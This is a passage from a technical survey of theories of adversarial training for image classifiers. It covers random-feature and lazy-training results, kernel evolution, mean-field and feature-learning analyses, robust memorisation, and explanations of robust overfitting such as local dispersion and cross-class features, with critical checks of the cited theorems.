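$$G(\theta)^2=\sum_{l,k}\theta_l\theta_k\,(w_l^\top w_k)\,\frac{\pi-\arccos(w_l^\top w_k)}{2\pi},$$

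in which the fraction is the probability that units $l$ and $k$ are both active. The robust training loss is then the average of $(|r_i|+\epsilon G(\theta))^2$ over the residuals $r_i$. This is the loss from linear regression with $G(\theta)$ in place of $\|w\|_2$.

The rest of the proof follows the linear case. Hassani and Javanmard replace the nonlinear part of each unit's output by independent Gaussian noise and prove that the limit stays the same. The Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem then reduces training to a min-max problem in five scalars. In the proportional regime, with $N$ growing in step with $n$ and $d$, the robust risk of the trained model converges to

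$$s^2\left(1+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,b+b^2\right).$$

Solving the scalar problem gives the clean risk $s^2$ and the ratio $b = \epsilon G(\theta)/s$, where $\epsilon G(\theta)$ is the shift. The clean risk is the lowest value that any output weights could reach plus an excess due to training. The lowest value is about $\tau^2+0.45$ for $N=d$ and $\tau^2+0.04$ for $N=10d$, so a model with few features cannot represent the linear target well.

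### When extra features hurt

With unlimited data, extra features could not raise the lowest achievable robust risk, because a larger model can always give them zero weight, but they can do harm when data is limited. Hassani and Javanmard find that without an attack the risk follows the usual double-descent curve, peaking at $N=n$ and reaching its lowest value with infinitely many features. Under attack, the peak moves to larger $N/n$ as $\epsilon$ grows. With $n=3d$, noiseless labels and $\epsilon$ up to 0.5, the robust risk is lowest at a finite ratio above 1 and rises beyond it. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and much more data ($n=100d$ or $1000d$), the robust risk rises across all the ratios they plot in one of their settings.

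At $n=3d$ and $\epsilon\ge1$, the trained model's robust risk stays above $1+\tau^2$, the risk of always predicting zero, at every ratio. Training could have set the weights to zero, so it must have found weights that had a lower robust loss on the training set but did worse on new inputs.

Other theorems seem to imply the opposite. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, among others, show that a network needs many parameters to fit its training labels exactly and still vary slowly with the input. Hassani and Javanmard reply that a robust model may not need to fit the labels exactly. Their own result depends on a linear target, which never requires nonlinear features, and a larger model might do better on a nonlinear target. With fixed hidden weights, the network also cannot learn features that are hard for an attack to change, which might be much of what adversarial training does in a real network.

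### The lazy regime

In the lazy regime the hidden weights move, but very little. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, consider the network

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_s^\top x),$$

with random signs $a_s$, standard Gaussian starting values for the coordinates of each $w_s$, and inputs of length 1. They call training lazy if every $w_s$ stays within $C/\sqrt m$ of its start, for some constant $C$. The $m$ small movements can still add up to a change of constant size in the score. Much of the theory of deep learning works in this regime, because there one can prove that gradient descent fits the training data and generalises.

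Wang and colleagues prove that such networks are not robust. For any given input $x$, with high probability over the random initial weights, one gradient step of length of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$ flips the prediction. The result holds simultaneously for all weights in the lazy regime, whichever algorithm found them. On any distribution of inputs of length 1, the robust error at a radius of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, is then at least 0.9 with high probability.

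The proof extends the argument for random networks to lazy training. The score still has constant size, since training changes it by at most a constant. It is harder to show that the input gradient still has length at least $\sqrt d/4$, because a ReLU unit's contribution to the gradient jumps when the unit switches on or off. A unit can switch during training only if its weighted sum started within about $C/\sqrt m$ of zero. Only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ units meet this condition, which is too few to change the gradient much.

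The same estimates show that the input gradient changes during training by a fraction that goes to zero as $d$ and $m$ grow, so a one-step attack along it has nearly the same direction at the end of training as at the start. The adversarial distribution of this attack barely changes, so training cannot make the network robust. Robustness would require shrinking the gradient relative to the score, but the assumption keeps both at the scale they have in a random network. Wang and colleagues note that their theorem also covers adversarial training, as long as the weights stay this close to their initial values.

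The theorem therefore seems to conflict with an earlier proof by Gao and colleagues that adversarial training of very wide networks reaches a low robust training error. That proof assumes that a robust network exists near the random initial weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be false, although the two papers differ in details such as the activation function.

The theorem also requires the width to be at least $d^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the lower limit is about 8.8 million hidden units, and the upper limit is 141 times the unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, no width would qualify until $d$ reached about three million. The effect doesn't seem to need such sizes. In experiments with trained two-layer networks, Wang and colleagues saw robust accuracy drop sharply at perturbations of order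 $1/\sqrt d$. Robust accuracy improved when they let the weights move farther from their initial values.

### A kernel that changes early and then settles

Whether real networks train lazily is a question one can measure. The neural tangent kernel of a network with output $f_\theta$ is

$$k_\theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)^\top\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x'),$$

which gives, to first order, how strongly a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. In the lazy regime the kernel stays fixed, and the network is a linear model in the fixed features $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$.

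In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), Loo, Hasani and colleagues tracked this kernel in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with L-infinity attacks of radius 4/255. They computed it on 500 training images after each epoch and compared epochs by cosine similarity. In both ordinary and adversarial training, the kernel changed rapidly at first and came close to its final form within about 30 of 100 epochs, but the two kinds of training led to different kernels. When they switched from ordinary to adversarial training after 50 epochs, the kernel changed again, but much less than at the beginning.

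The frozen-kernel assumption fails in the early epochs, when the network learns its features, and becomes a fair approximation later. But the measurements use clean images, and kernels that are similar on clean images may differ on perturbed ones. Even with a frozen kernel, the network is linear in its weights but still nonlinear in its input, so the inner maximisation is as hard as before and the perturbations it finds still depend on the weights.

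To find out what the learned kernel contributes to robustness, Loo and colleagues froze it and trained a new linear model on its features, using only clean images. They removed the original network's output, so any robustness had to come from the features. The table shows robust accuracy with the kernel from epoch 100.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training throughout | 51.8% | 24.4% |
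| Clean training on the kernel from adversarial training | 55.5% | 27.4% |
| Clean training on the kernel from ordinary training | 41.4% | 14.2% |

The figure for CIFAR-10 was 62.1% with the adversarial kernel from about epoch 10. Even ordinary training produced a considerably robust kernel, although the network it came from had almost no robustness. Loo and colleagues also report 76.1% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training on top of a fixed kernel. If these results hold up, much of what adversarial training achieves happens while the features are changing, and lazy theory leaves out that change.

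### A mean-field theory of deep networks

One theory covers networks of any depth by dropping the perturbation from the equations altogether. In *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023) study networks with $L$ layers of large width $N$ and random weights. The variance of each weight is $\sigma_w^2/N$. They consider plain networks, in which each layer feeds only the next, and residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. The adversarial loss is the largest change that a perturbation can make in the network's output,

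$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q,$$

and training adds it to an ordinary loss.

Kumano and colleagues prove that in a very wide random ReLU network the entries of the input Jacobian $J(x)$ are independent Gaussians with variance $\omega^L/d$. For ReLU, $\omega$ is $\sigma_w^2/2$ in a plain network and $1+\sigma_w^2/2$ in a residual one. From this they derive the bound

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q\le\epsilon\,\beta_{p,q}\,\omega^{L/2}.$$

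The factor $\beta_{p,q}$ depends only on the two norms and the input and output dimensions. For L2 perturbations, with output change measured as the largest change in any output, it is 1 in every dimension. For L-infinity perturbations and the same output measure, it is $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$, about 22 for MNIST. The Gaussian result holds for an input chosen without knowledge of the weights, but an attacker chooses $\delta$ after seeing them. The bound therefore relies on $J$ keeping its typical size at inputs the attacker selects. In tests on random networks the bound was tight, though a few samples slightly exceeded it, which Kumano and colleagues attribute to the finite width.

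They then train on the bound in place of the loss. The bound depends on the weights only through $\omega$, a function of the average squared weight, so its gradient shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. The weight variance therefore falls linearly with time at first, at a rate proportional to $\epsilon\beta_{p,q}/N$ if $\omega$ starts at 1. The choice of norm affects only the rate of this decline.

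Kumano and colleagues base their claim about depth on this decline. In a plain network, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by $\sigma_w^2/2$ on its way back to the input. A deep plain network can train only if this factor is very close to 1, which careful initialisation can achieve. But if adversarial training then lowers the variance by 20%, a 20-layer network passes back only $0.8^{20}$, about 1%, of the squared gradient. In a residual network, the factor is $1+\sigma_w^2/2$, which never falls below 1, so a smaller variance only makes the gradients more stable. Kumano and colleagues conclude that deep, narrow plain networks are not adversarially trainable in general, while residual ones are. Greater width helps plain networks by slowing the decline.

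Their experiments on MNIST agree with the pattern. Under adversarial training with $\epsilon=0.3$, a plain 20-layer network failed to fit the training data at width 256 but succeeded at width 512, whereas ordinary training worked at every depth and width they tried. It is less clear whether the falling variance caused the failures. The experiment that tested the variance formula used wider networks with 10 layers, and the variance stayed within about 0.1% of its starting value for 2,000 steps. A fall of that size would hardly affect the gradients of even a 20-layer network.

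The theory also predicts that networks lose capacity, as measured by the Fisher–Rao norm, which reflects how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. This norm starts proportional to $L$ and then declines at a rate proportional to $L^2/N$, so deeper networks start with more capacity but lose it faster unless their width grows as well.

All of this assumes that the weights remain independent Gaussians, as they are at the start, so it describes only the early steps of training. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that some of the theorems diverge from real behaviour as training continues. The networks also lack the normalisation layers used in most practical deep networks. A more serious limitation for describing the adversarial distribution is that the theory replaces every perturbation with a bound on its effect, so it cannot give the location of any perturbed input.

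### Learning robust features

In the remaining work on two-layer networks, the hidden weights move far enough to learn features. Allen-Zhu and Li began this work with *Feature Purification*, which studies two-class data from a sparse coding model, where each input combines a few elements of a fixed dictionary. In their account, ordinary training leaves small, dense mixtures of dictionary elements in the hidden weights. An attack can exploit these mixtures, and adversarial training removes them.

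Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, use data that look more like images and have any number of classes. An input consists of $P$ patches, each a $d$-dimensional vector. Every class $j$ has a robust feature $u_j$ and a non-robust feature $v_j$. In an input of class $y$, a few patches contain the robust feature with a large coefficient, $\alpha_p u_y$, plus noise. This feature is like the ears of a cat. The many other patches contain the non-robust feature with a small coefficient, $\beta_p v_y$, plus noise. This feature is like faint texture in the background. The attack is an L-infinity perturbation whose radius $\epsilon$ is well below $\alpha_p$ but large enough to cancel $\beta_p$.

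The learner is a small convolutional network, which applies the same hidden weights to every patch and adds up the results. Its activation behaves like a cubic near zero and like a ReLU further out. Li and Li say the problem is too nonlinear for them to derive the exact maximiser, so they analyse an attack that takes one gradient step on the input, clipped to the ball. The attack's loss is minus the score of the correct class.

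Each hidden weight vector for class $i$ stays close to $A u_i+B v_i$, so the analysis can follow two numbers per unit. In ordinary training they grow at first as

$$\Delta A\propto A^2\sum_p\alpha_p^3,\qquad \Delta B\propto B^2\sum_p\beta_p^3,$$

where each sum runs over the patches that contain the feature. In the paper's simulation, one patch has $\alpha=2$ and fifteen have $\beta=1$, so the sums are 8 and 15. The difference seems modest, but growth proportional to the square magnifies it. If $A$ and $B$ start out equal, $A$ has only about doubled by the time $B$ becomes large. The network then fits the training data with the non-robust features, and the gradient that would have increased $A$ fades.

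Li and Li prove that ordinary training produces a network with almost no clean test errors but a robust test error close to 100%. The network is fooled by a perturbation that does not depend on its weights, which replaces each $\beta_p v_y$ with $\epsilon v_{y'}$, the non-robust feature of a random wrong class.

Adversarial training has two phases. In the first, the weights are so small that the gradient step on the input is tiny, and training proceeds almost as if there were no attack. The second phase begins once $B$ has grown enough for the attack to cancel the non-robust features. $B$ then stops growing because its patches no longer contain anything useful. $A$ keeps growing and eventually dominates, because the attack can remove only a fraction $\epsilon/\alpha_p$ of a robust feature. With the simulation's $\epsilon=1.2$, 40% of the robust feature remains. $A$ came to dominate after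 about 150 epochs in the simulation, and until then clean accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero. Li and Li prove that the trained network has a robust test error close to zero, even against the exact worst-case perturbation.

The first phase may occur only because of the attack Li and Li chose, which takes a step proportional to the gradient. An exact maximiser is not limited in this way and could cancel the non-robust features from the start, which would leave the network nothing to learn from them. The usual sign-based attacks also use their full step size however small the gradient is. Li and Li leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks, such as PGD, to future work.

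The data also make the attack unusually easy to follow. Each feature lies along its own coordinate axis, so an L-infinity attack can change every feature separately. In images, features share pixels, so the attack has to divide the same budget among them. The radius $\epsilon$ is also large compared with the noise, which in the simulation has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, a twelfth of $\epsilon$.

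Li and Li looked for the same pattern in larger networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They built a "robust" version of each dataset by finding images that an adversarially trained network represents like the originals, and a "non-robust" version in the same way using an ordinarily trained network. Ordinary training mainly raised accuracy on the non-robust version, while adversarial training strengthened learning on the robust one. This fits the theory, but the test is partly circular because Li and Li defined robust features as whatever an adversarially trained network represents.

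### Robust memorisation

A robust test error near zero is far from what adversarial training achieves in practice, where the robust training error can be low and the robust test error high. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) change the data and prove the less happy outcome. Each input now has one signal patch, $\alpha y w^\star$, and several patches of pure noise perpendicular to $w^\star$. With their choice of activation and weights, the network simplifies to

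$$f(x)=\frac12\sum_{r}\sum_{j}(w_r^\top x_j)^q,$$

where $q$ is an odd number such as 3, $r$ runs over the hidden units and $j$ over the patches.

The attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along $w^\star$, by at most $\delta$ (now a number). With this restriction, the worst-case perturbation again has a formula. Let $U=\sum_r(w_r^\top w^\star)^q$ measure how much of the signal the network has learned. Whenever $U$ is positive, the worst-case perturbation is $-\delta y w^\star$, which shrinks the signal from $\alpha$ to $\alpha-\delta$. This perturbation depends on the weights only through the condition that $U$ is positive. Once the network has begun to learn the signal, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training on a mixture of the clean data and one fixed perturbed dataset.

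The theorem takes $\delta$ just below $\alpha$, so the attack removes nearly all of the signal. Li and Li divide training into three phases:

1. The network learns the signal until it classifies clean inputs correctly.
2. Learning of the signal almost stops. Clean examples no longer produce much gradient, and perturbed ones contain hardly any signal. If 1% of the signal remains and $q=3$, its contribution to the score is a millionth of what it was.
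3. To fit the perturbed training examples, the network memorises the noise in each of them.

At the end of training, the clean test error and the robust training error are both close to zero, but the robust test error is at least about one half. The noise in a new input is different, so what the network has memorised doesn't help.

This failure comes from training, because a robust solution exists for any $\delta<\alpha$. The noise is exactly perpendicular to $w^\star$, so a linear classifier that sums $w^{\star\top}x_j$ over the patches would have no robust errors. In Li and Li's simulation, the network reached 98.5% accuracy on clean test data, 100% on perturbed training data and 17.5% on perturbed test data. But the simulation used $\delta=\alpha=10$, which lets the attack erase the signal completely, so no classifier could be robust. It therefore illustrates the memorisation but does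 not show that training missed a robust solution.

Li and Li also show that a network of moderate size that classifies clean data well needs only about $nD$ extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to memorise the balls around $n$ training examples of dimension $D$. For some data distributions, true robustness requires a number of parameters exponential in $D$. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, making a residual network ten times wider raised its robust training accuracy from 64.2% to 99.6%, but its robust test accuracy remained substantially lower.

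### Perturbing the data only once

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, remove the feedback between weights and perturbations. They train a classifier on clean data, perturb the training data once against it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They propose this as a tractable surrogate for adversarial training with new perturbations at every step. Their theory covers linear classifiers on Gaussian features, so the perturbation has a formula and the second classifier's weights satisfy an equation in one unknown.

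They use the surrogate to study spurious features, which agree with the label for most but not all training examples, as the background does in photographs of water birds and land birds. They ask whether adversarial perturbations make the second classifier rely more on such a feature, which would hurt its performance on balanced test data. Under L-infinity attacks, the perturbations can reduce this reliance if the spurious correlation is moderate. If the correlation is strong, they reduce it only when the true feature separates the classes more clearly than the spurious one.

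A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose both features have mean size 1 and the spurious one agrees with the label in 60% of examples. Its average strength is then $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. An attack with $\epsilon=0.01$ removes 5% of that strength, but 1% of the true feature's.

Wang, Pan and Wang also ran adversarial training with new perturbations at every step, on synthetic data with two features, and found the same patterns. This agreement is expected for L-infinity attacks, because the perturbation against a linear classifier depends only on the signs of its weights, and with $\epsilon=0.01$ the signs rarely differ between the clean and the robust classifier. When the signs match, perturbing the data once gives exactly the data that full adversarial training ends up with. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about networks, in which the perturbations can change while every weight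 keeps its sign.

The surrogate can fail even for a linear model if $\epsilon$ is large enough. In the one-feature game based on the work of Balcan and colleagues, perturbing the data once and retraining completes only the first move in the endless cycle, whereas taking small steps with fresh perturbations keeps the weight close to zero. Wang, Pan and Wang describe a complete theory of training with perturbations at every step as an open problem.

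## Measurements of the adversarial distribution in deep networks

Even without a theory of training with fresh perturbations, researchers can save a deep network at chosen points in its training and study samples from its adversarial distribution at each point. Tian and Mao did this to investigate robust overfitting, in which the robust test error rises late in adversarial training while the robust training error keeps falling. In Tian's thesis, which extends their paper, a CIFAR-10 network has almost no robust errors on its training images but a robust error of 51.4% on test images. By comparison, after ordinary training, a network that fits its clean training images perfectly misclassifies only about 4% of clean test images.

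### Training a fresh network at each checkpoint

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network adversarially and save its weights at several checkpoints.
2. For each checkpoint, perturb all training and test images once, using PGD against the saved weights.
3. Train a new network on the perturbed training images, from random starting weights and by ordinary training, until it makes no training errors.
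4. Measure the new network's error on the perturbed test images.

The new network trains on a fixed dataset, so its test error should indicate how hard the adversarial distribution at that checkpoint is to learn. Tian and Mao repeated the experiments five times with different random seeds. They used residual networks and ten steps of PGD with $\epsilon=8/255$ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also ran experiments with $\epsilon=4/255$ on a reduced version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, such as dogs and trucks. The table shows the new network's test error for two checkpoints on each dataset.

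| Dataset | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6% (epoch 80) | 23.89% (epoch 120) |
| CIFAR-100 | 19% (epoch 80) | 48.99% (epoch 120) |
| Reduced ImageNet | 21.65% (epoch 20) | 38.52% (epoch 60) |

On all three datasets, the error rose at about the time robust overfitting began. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the error stayed low throughout. Tian and Mao also varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. More weight decay reduced both the new network's test error and the gap between robust training error and robust test error, while removing it increased both.

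The size of the rise on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. In the thesis, Tian used a smaller residual network and found an error of 27.68% at epoch 120. For epoch 80, the thesis gives 3.6% in one place and 11.38% in another. The error grows by a factor of almost 8 from the lower figure and 2.4 from the higher one.

### A mismatch between the perturbed sets

Tian and Mao treat the perturbed training and test images as independent samples from the same distribution. This would be correct if the saved network had not been trained on any of the images, but it was trained on the training images. Late in adversarial training, PGD rarely changes the network's prediction on a training image but does so on about half of the test images. The perturbations therefore fool the saved network much more often on the images used to test the new network than on the images used to train it.

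This mismatch grows as robust overfitting sets in, so it could raise the new network's test error even if the adversarial distribution were no harder to learn. The learning curves in Tian's thesis fit this explanation. With perturbations from epoch 200, a large gap between training and test error appeared by about the 20th epoch of the new network's training, long before that network had fitted all its training images. On clean images, the gap was small at that stage. To separate the two causes, one could train adversarially on half of the images and run the retraining experiment entirely on the other half.

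The errors at early checkpoints may also be low because PGD uses the true label to compute each perturbation, which can add evidence of that label to the image. In a two-class linear model, the two classes receive opposite perturbations. If the perturbations against a deep network are similarly regular early in training, the new network may learn to recognise the pattern, then lose this advantage as the pattern breaks up.

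### Local dispersion

To explain the rising error, Tian and Mao measure how much the result of PGD depends on its starting point. Let $P_t(x+\rho)$ be the endpoint of PGD against the weights at checkpoint $t$ when it starts from $x+\rho$ and stays within the norm ball around $x$. The local dispersion is

$$\gamma_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\|P_t(x+\rho)-P_t(x+\rho')\|_2^2,$$

where $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are independent and uniform in the ball. It equals twice the sum of the variances of the endpoint's coordinates.

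For a two-class linear classifier with no zero weights, PGD under L-infinity reaches the same corner from every starting point, so the local dispersion is zero. In the earlier example with 100 inputs and $\epsilon=1$, each coordinate ends at $-1$ a quarter of the time and at $1$ otherwise, which gives a dispersion of 150. The maximum dispersion in $d$ dimensions is $2d\epsilon^2$, which is 200 in that example and about 6 for CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$.

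Tian and Mao estimated the dispersion of each test image from 250 pairs of starting points. Dispersion increased during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet, and decreased on MNIST. On all four datasets, it rose or fell with the new network's test error.

The thesis uses a slightly different definition, in which small Gaussian noise moves the input and the ball moves with it. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step, the average dispersion on CIFAR-10 was between about 0.12 and 0.22. A single colour value that jumps from one limit to the other contributes $4\epsilon^2$, or about 0.004, so the measured dispersion is equivalent to about 30 to 55 of an image's 3,072 values jumping. By this measure, the perturbations of two nearly identical images agree almost everywhere, even late in training.

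### Shorter perturbations that point in more directions

Tian and Mao also found that perturbations became shorter during training while the angles between them widened. Together, these changes can raise or lower the dispersion, because the distance between two perturbations of length $r$ at an angle $\varphi$ is $2r\sin(\varphi/2)$. If the length falls from 1.5 to 1.4 while the angle widens from 30° to 45°, the distance grows from 0.78 to 1.07. If the length falls to 0.9 and the angle widens to 40°, the distance shrinks to 0.62. On MNIST the angles widened too, but the dispersion fell.

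The printed formula for the angle uses the perturbed images instead of the perturbations, which is probably a misprint. The angle between two nearby images depends mostly on the distance between them, so an angle computed with the printed formula should have fallen along with the dispersion on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, ten PGD steps of $2/255$ can move any colour value to its limit from any start, provided that its gradient keeps the same sign and the valid brightness range allows it. If every value reached its limit, the perturbation would have length 1.74. The brightness range is the same at every checkpoint, so the perturbations must have become shorter during training because more gradients changed sign during the attack or vanished. This suggests that the loss became less linear within the ball over that time.

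Tian and Mao conjecture that the decision boundary first becomes smooth and later bends into a more complex shape to fit the perturbed training images. Perturbations from nearby starting points would then lead towards different parts of the boundary. Tian and Mao did not measure the boundary's shape.

Local dispersion concerns the perturbations of a single image, whereas *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbations of different images in the same class. These perturbations were less similar after adversarial training with one-step attacks than after training with PGD.

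### A bound on the generalisation gap

Tian and Mao support their explanation with a theorem, which assumes that every image is a hidden anchor plus uniform noise from the norm ball, and that the noise does not change the label. Intuitively, if the dispersion is small, two noisy versions of an anchor remain close after perturbation, so a network trained on one should handle the other. But two different photographs rarely share an anchor, so this closeness helps little with new images.

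Let $f$ be a loss function with values between 0 and $B$ that changes by at most $\beta$ per unit change in the input. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\tau$, the average of $f$ over $m$ perturbed examples differs from its expectation by at most

$$\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt m}\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\gamma_t}+\epsilon\sqrt d\Big)+\frac{2B}{\sqrt m}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\tau}\Big).$$

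Dispersion appears only in the first bracket, where it is added to a fixed term $\epsilon\sqrt d$. Since $\gamma_t$ is at most $2d\epsilon^2$, the dispersion term is at most $\sqrt2$ times the fixed term, so dispersion can change their sum by a factor of at most 2.4. With the thesis's measured dispersion values of 0.12 and 0.22, the bracket rises by only 6%, from 2.09 to 2.21, while the new network's test error more than doubles.

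The theorem also requires $f$ to be fixed before anyone draws the sample. For a fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, already limits the difference to

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\tau)}{2m}},$$

without any reference to dispersion or to $\beta$. For $m=50{,}000$ and $\tau=0.05$ this is $0.006B$, whereas the last term of the theorem alone is $0.02B$. Neither result applies to the retrained network, because its weights depend on the sample.

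In the thesis, Tian states a stronger version that bounds the largest gap over a class of networks, which would cover the retrained one. In the proof, Tian assigns each example a random sign and averages over the signs before choosing the worst network. This treats one network as the worst for all signs, although the worst network may depend on them.

A counterexample shows that the stronger version cannot hold as stated. If 10,000 training inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, any two are almost certainly more than 1 apart. Suppose the loss is twice the distance to the nearest training input, capped at 1. It is then zero on every training input and 1 on almost every new one, so the gap is about 1. With perturbations small enough to ignore, the thesis's bound on the expected gap is only 0.02. A valid bound for all networks at once would need some measure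 of how easily the class can memorise, which the theorem does not include.

### What the correlation shows

Without the theorem, the evidence for dispersion is that it rises and falls with the new network's test error. Many quantities change steadily during training, so two of them can be correlated without one causing the other. Changes in the learning rate may drive both dispersion and test error. Figures elsewhere in Tian's thesis show adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with learning rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. If the retraining experiments used the same schedule, the first cut falls between epochs 80 and 120, where the error jumps.

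The weight decay experiments are stronger evidence because they compare different runs at the same stage. But weight decay also limits how closely a network fits its training images, which affects the mismatch between the perturbed sets. A more direct test would change the dispersion while holding the fit to the training images constant.

The jump on CIFAR-10 spans 40 epochs, or about 15,600 weight updates. The measurements therefore show that the adversarial distribution changes over a long stretch of training, but not how far it moves in one update. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that more frequent checkpoints can reveal what sparse ones miss. In one-step training, catastrophic overfitting looked abrupt and had no consistent warning with one checkpoint per epoch, but checkpoints every 100 batches revealed a short warning period.

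### Rival explanations of robust overfitting

Tian and Mao review several other explanations of robust overfitting. One is that training ends in a sharp minimum, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. Another is that the network learns label noise, because a perturbed image keeps its original label even if that label no longer describes it well. Kanai and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the non-smoothness of the adversarial loss, and their smoothing method also reduced overfitting.

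Hameed and Buesser pointed out that two explanations of robust overfitting seem to contradict each other. One is that it comes from memorising examples with a high adversarial loss, and the other is that it comes from fitting examples with a low adversarial loss. Proponents of the second explanation remove some of the low-loss examples during training. Tian and Mao add that the proposed remedies reduce the robust test error by only a few percentage points, which may mean that robust overfitting has several causes.

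Most of the other explanations are compatible. A network has to memorise wrong labels to fit them, and doing so may lead it to a sharp minimum. Tian and Mao themselves conjecture that the boundary bends because the network memorises perturbed images, and that the perturbations spread only afterwards. Dispersion would then be more an effect of memorisation than a separate cause.

Later work also points to memorisation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines test images that a network classified robustly at its best checkpoint but not at its last. At the last checkpoint, the network still classified the clean images correctly, but it had become much more sensitive to perturbations of them. The paper attributes this to noise that the network had memorised from its training data. Li and Li's theory of robust memorisation predicts the same combination of good clean accuracy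 and poor robustness.

### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer a different explanation. Some classes share features, as cars and trucks share wheels. These features help rule out the remaining classes, but they also raise the scores of wrong classes that share them. Once the robust training loss is low, a network can reduce it further by relying less on shared features, and Wei and colleagues argue that this makes the network less robust on new images.

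To measure the effect, they perturb the test images against each checkpoint and compute how much each feature in the network's last hidden layer contributes to the score of the true class. They average these contributions within each class and take the cosine similarity between each class's average and every other's. The sharing score is the sum of the positive similarities, which can reach 90 with ten classes. The table shows this score and the robust test accuracy for a residual network on CIFAR-10.

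| Checkpoint | Trained with $\epsilon=8/255$ | Trained with $\epsilon=12/255$ | Trained with $\epsilon=16/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7, 36.9% | 15.6, 29.8% | 14.4, 23.8% |
| Best | 25.6, 47.8% | 18.9, 38.7% | 17.5, 31.3% |
| Last | 9.0, 42.5% | 8.7, 34.1% | 8.4, 28.1% |

The sharing score and the accuracy both fell from the best checkpoint to the last, and fell less when $\epsilon$ was larger. With soft labels from a teacher network, neither changed much. But the score does not determine robustness. At every $\epsilon$ in the table, the network had a higher score but was less robust at epoch 10 than at the end.

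Wei and colleagues also analyse a linear model with three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares one. All features have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ where they are present. An L-infinity attack can reduce a feature's contribution to the gap between two classes by $2\epsilon$. The worst wrong class is the one that lacks the weaker of the true class's two shared features, and the weaker one has mean $\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi$. Training therefore gives shared features zero weight once $\epsilon$ exceeds

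$$\frac12\left(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\right),$$

while a class's own feature keeps a positive weight up to $\epsilon=\mu/2$. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the thresholds are 0.36 and 0.5. Between them, the model drops the shared features although using them would make it more robust, because two noisy features together are more reliable than one. The theorem compares models trained with different $\epsilon$, however, and not stages of a single run, so the claim about late training rests on the measurements.

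### Transformers

Tian and Mao ran their retraining experiments on convolutional networks. Wei and colleagues also tested DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses the image to compute attention weights, which set how much each patch contributes. DeiT-Ti's use of shared features fell from the best checkpoint to the last, as it did in the convolutional networks.

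Fitting the perturbed training data does not have to harm a transformer's robustness. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove this for a simplified transformer with one attention layer. In their data, one patch contains a class signal $\mu$, now a vector, and the others contain noise. The attacker may change each patch by at most $r$ in the L2 norm. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and $r$ is moderate, the robust training loss approaches zero and the robust test error is at most

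$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{r}{\|\mu\|_2}\right)^2\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the patch dimension and $\mathrm{SNR}$ is the ratio of signal to noise. Raising $r$ from zero to half the signal's length divides the exponent by four. As $r$ approaches the full length of the signal, the guarantee disappears. Li and Li proved that robust memorisation occurs in a similar situation, where the attack removes almost the entire signal.

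The attack also changes the kind of model the transformer becomes. When $r$ is small, training makes the attention weights favour the signal patch. For larger $r$, still within the range of the theorem, Zhang and colleagues show that the perturbations cancel the updates that would separate signal from noise. The attention weights then stay nearly equal, so the transformer reduces to a linear function of the average patch. The dual-norm formula then again approximates the worst-case perturbation, and all patches of a class move by the same vector.

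## Generalisation bounds that do without a description of the distribution

Zhang and colleagues could bound the robust test error of their transformer because they had chosen the distribution of its data. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, but theorists can still bound the robust generalisation gap, which is the robust risk minus the average worst-case loss on the training examples. They do this using general properties, such as the size of the weights or the smoothness of the loss, without knowing where in the norm ball the perturbed inputs lie.

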